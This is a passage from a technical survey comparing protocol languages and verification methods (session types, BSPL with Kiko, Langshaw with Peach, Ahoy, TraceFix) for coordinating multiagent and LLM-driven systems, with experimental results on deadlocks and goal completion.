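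*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) turns these rules into a Python library. An adapter gives the agent's code a form for each message the agent may send, with the known values filled in. The code selects which forms to complete, and the adapter checks the completed forms before sending anything. If the code completes both "accept" and "reject" for the same `ID`, the adapter sends neither. The code can also compare sessions, for example to accept the cheapest of several sellers' offers.

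The adapter also checks incoming messages and discards any that contradict what the agent has seen. This helps when a buyer tells the escrow agent, E, a lower price than the seller, S, offered. E never saw the offer, so it can't detect the lie, but the "paid" message carries the price to S, whose adapter can compare it with the original offer.

Christie and colleagues prove that agents using the adapter reach only states that the protocol allows, and that suitable code can produce every run the protocol allows if all messages arrive. Kiko uses UDP, a simple internet transport that can lose or reorder messages. Receiving the same message a second time has no further effect, so agents can resend messages safely. Most session-type theorems assume that the network never loses a message.

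### The case against fixed orders

*An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (Chopra, Christie and Singh, 2019) compares five languages on seven criteria. BSPL fully met all seven, while Scribble, which represents session types in the comparison, fully met only one, support for messages that take time to arrive. Singh designed BSPL, and the criteria come from the three researchers' own architecture, so the individual examples are more informative than the score.

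In one example, a buyer orders an item. The buyer may then pay first or the seller may ship first, and the two messages may cross. BSPL allows this because each message needs only the information in the order. Scribble rejects an attempt to write the two sequences as a choice, because the buyer would start one branch and the seller the other.

Session types can recover part of this freedom. If the global type puts the payment first, asynchronous subtyping lets the seller ship before it reads the payment. Stutz and D'Osualdo's protocol state machines can directly require both agents to send before either reads. The BSPL protocol also lets each agent wait for the other to go first, which neither of these methods allows. A BSPL protocol specifies which messages an agent may send but not which ones it must send, so a buyer waiting for the goods and a seller waiting for the payment both comply,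 even though the sale never happens.

Chopra and colleagues handle duties in a separate layer of commitments. A buyer might commit to pay within three days of delivery. The firms can then detect an overdue payment, which an ordinary monitor can't, but the commitment doesn't make the buyer pay.

Their objection to ordered channels is harder to answer. If a buyer sends "want" and then "will pay", a seller with a session type has to read them in that order, so it relies on the network to preserve the order. Chopra and colleagues point out that many small devices cannot store messages to sort them, and that sorting adds delay. Li's work covers networks without ordering, but most theorems about programs still assume ordered channels. Ordinary servers can easily meet this assumption because TCP, a standard internet transport, provides ordering within a connection. The assumption fits A2A less well,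 because A2A notifications can arrive twice or not at all.

Ordered channels also don't guarantee the order of messages from different senders. In the escrow protocol, "paid" can reach the seller before "accept". A seller that follows its local type leaves "paid" in the queue until it has read "accept", whereas a BSPL seller can use "paid" immediately. Chopra and colleagues give a similar example with a bank and regard the enforced wait as interference with the agent's autonomy.

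The wait causes no deadlock if "accept" arrives, so the objection is about speed and freedom, not safety. Asynchronous subtyping doesn't remove the wait, because a seller that always read "paid" first would get stuck after a rejection. The local types of Prokić and colleagues let a participant listen for messages from two senders at once, which is closer to what BSPL allows.

Chopra and colleagues also argue that an agent following one Scribble protocol can't take part in another, because messages from the second would violate the first. This is too strong as a criticism of session types in general. The original 2008 theory lets a program join several sessions, although it doesn't guarantee that they all finish, as the example of Coppo and colleagues showed. Kiko's theorems don't show that combined protocols finish either, although in one of its examples a buyer asks for approval under one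 protocol before buying under another.

The criticism about content is correct for ordinary session types. Scribble checks that the item in an offer is text, but not that it is the item the buyer requested, so a seller can answer a request for figs with an offer of jam. Refinement types can add this condition, and BSPL already covers it with its rule that each parameter has one value per session.

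Chopra and colleagues concede that a comparison of what each approach can verify may favor session types. For example, Keskin and colleagues' liveness proof has no counterpart in Kiko, whose theorems don't require an agent to send anything.

### Langshaw and the right to set a value

In some protocols, two agents may set the same value at the same time. Singh, Christie and Chopra (2024), in *Langshaw*, present a successor to BSPL that deals with such conflicts directly. The designer describes actions instead of individual messages and adds three kinds of rule:

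- "Sayso" ranks the roles that may set a value. For example, buyer and seller may both name the item, but the buyer has priority.
- "Nono" forbids two actions from occurring in the same session.
- "Nogo" lets one action block another from happening later, but not the reverse.

A compiler translates the protocol into BSPL and adds the messages needed for coordination. In the example, the seller can't name an item until the buyer has sent a message giving up its priority.

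A checker looks for runs that break a "nono" rule or never finish. Singh and colleagues give the example of a purchase protocol with a nono rule that forbids rejection and delivery from occurring in the same session. They remove a separate rule that prevents the buyer from both accepting and rejecting. The buyer can now accept, wait until the seller has instructed a shipper, and reject just as the shipper delivers. Neither agent can see the other's action in time, so the checker reports the protocol as unsafe. Checking whether every run finishes took between 0.2 milliseconds and 0.9 seconds on 13 small protocols.

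### Peach and a real shop protocol

Peach is a programming library that does for Langshaw what Kiko does for BSPL. *Strabo* applies it to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a Google-led standard that shopping agents can use to buy from online shops. UCP defines its messages with data formats and prose, and relies on the unstated assumption that a customer's agent waits for each reply. If the agent changes an order and immediately completes it, the change may arrive late and the shop may process the old order.

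The Langshaw version makes the dependencies explicit. The customer's agent can complete a checkout only after the shop has confirmed it, and can't change its contents. To revise an order, the agent cancels the checkout and creates another, so an observer can't tell a revision from a real cancellation.

In the test, a Peach agent completed checkouts with Google's reference shop server through a program that translates Langshaw actions into web requests. The agent took 97 lines of code and the translator 163, compared with 915 for Google's sample client. The test shows that the connection is feasible, but it used no language model and didn't systematically check conformance to UCP. The design also relies on a shared server that keeps the state of each session, so independent firms would have to agree on who runs it. *Strabo* leaves a version without the server to future work.

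### Ahoy and a model that picks the message

Programmers using Kiko write code to choose among the permitted messages. In *Ahoy*, Joshi, Singh and Chopra give this choice to a language model. The prompt explains BSPL and contains the protocol, the user's goal, the messages so far and the forms for the permitted messages. The model picks a form and fills it in, and Kiko's adapter checks the completed form.

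The tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 in a few short scenarios. As a buyer, the agent received quotes of $5 and $4 for a pen and accepted the lower one. This took 20 seconds and four model calls. It also completed two protocols at once, as a buyer in one and a merchant in the other, in 70 seconds without mixing up their values. When the user wanted fast delivery, it chose the express option. When a request for a trolley arrived during a purchase, it handled both orders and kept the trolley within its budget of $29.99.

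The adapter never had to reject a message, so the tests show that the model could follow these protocols, but not how it would react to a rejection. Joshi and colleagues did not compare the agent with one that lacked the adapter, and they leave tests with other models to future work.

### TraceFix and repair by counterexample

Another option is to describe each agent as a small program and let a model checker search all their joint states. Zheng and colleagues used TLA+ in a similar way to find security faults in A2A and MCP. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, use it to correct coordination protocols that a language model has drafted:

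1. The model reads a description of the task. It lists the agents, the resources they share, and the channels between them with the permitted labels.
2. It writes each agent's behaviour in PlusCal, a notation that translates into TLA+. Where an agent may decide either way, the program contains both branches.
3. The model checker, TLC, looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages left unread at the end.
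4. If TLC finds a fault, the model receives the faulty run and edits the agents' behaviour. TLC then checks the new version.
5. Once the protocol passes, each agent gets its part of the PlusCal text in its prompt, and a monitor checks its operations as it runs.

TLC normally allows at most three messages in a channel and reports a fault if a run exceeds this limit. If a protocol passes, the limit therefore has not caused the search to miss any runs.

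In one task, seven agents write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. A data analyst stops after answering each researcher's first request, but a reviewer then asks one researcher for a revision, and the researcher sends the analyst another request. The analyst has already stopped and never reads it, so the researcher waits for the analyst, the reviewer for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. The model changed the analyst to continue until every researcher has finished. After a second repair, this time to the reviewer, TLC searched 7.7 million states and found no fault.

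Xia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write protocols for 48 tasks. Thirty protocols passed the first check, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. Only 4 of the protocols for the 16 hardest tasks passed the first check. Of the 29 repairs, 20 dealt with deadlocks. Checking each finished protocol took less than a minute.

Five of the repairs were needed because TLC ran out of time, not because it found a fault. These repairs lowered the queue limit in the specification or simplified how it represents retries after a failure, while the running agents kept the original retries. The check therefore covers less than the agents do.

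### Deadlocks after a successful check

Xia and colleagues then ran the tasks with four ways of coordinating the agents. Some runs included deliberate failures. With GPT-5 mini, each method had 432 runs:

| Method | Average share of goals met | Runs meeting every goal | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked protocol in the prompt, with a monitor | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Checked protocol in the prompt, no such monitor | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
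| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents share a chat room, with no protocol | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The last column includes livelocks, in which agents keep acting without making progress. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations across its 432 runs. With a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, the average share of goals met fell by about 15 percentage points for the methods with a monitor or mediator, and by 30 to 36 points for the other two.

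Even with a monitor, 8.8% of runs got stuck, although TLC had found the protocols free of deadlock. The monitor checks that an agent uses a permitted channel, label or lock, but not that it acts in the right order. Xia and colleagues suggest tracking each agent's position in its program, which monitors based on local types already do. The mediator's results suggest that stricter control may have a drawback. It had the fewest stuck runs, but when a tool failed unexpectedly, it could not adapt and left goals unfinished.

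Repairing protocols that failed the check also reduced the share of runs that got stuck, from 31.1% to 14.1%, in a separate test of 15 tasks, all with the monitor.

TraceFix does not check liveness, because some legitimate protocols contain loops that may never end, such as one in which a reviewer keeps rejecting drafts. It also assumes that one designer can write every agent's part. Firms with private agents would instead have to supply descriptions of how those agents behave.

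### Comparing the methods

In the last column, the new agent adds a role to the system instead of filling an existing one.

| Method | What the firms share | What is guaranteed if agents conform | How the check scales | When a new agent joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global type and separate checks | The whole global type | Safety and no deadlock, and liveness if the type is balanced | Polynomial time for common projections | Write a new global type and recheck every program whose part changed |
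| Joint check | A local type for every agent | The properties the firms choose to check | The number of states can multiply with each role | Repeat the whole check |
| Gateways | The interface roles | Safety and no deadlock, if each system has them and the interfaces are compatible | Each firm checks its own system | Connect it through an unused interface role |
| BSPL or Langshaw | Every message and the information it needs | Only permitted messages, but no duty to send any | Under a second for small Langshaw protocols | Extend the protocol and check it again |
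| Model checking, as in TraceFix | A description of every agent's behaviour | No deadlock and no leftover messages, but not liveness | Up to 7.7 million states in under a minute, though some searches time out | Extend the model and repeat the whole check |

Adding a role to a BSPL protocol may not require changes to the other agents' code. In an example from Christie and colleagues, a seller delivers once `payment` has a value. The firms then add a bank so that the buyer can pay by transfer. The bank's message sets `payment` just as the buyer's message did, so the seller's adapter needs the new protocol but its decision code doesn't change. With session types, the seller would have a new local type that includes a message from the bank, and its developer would have to change the program and check it again.
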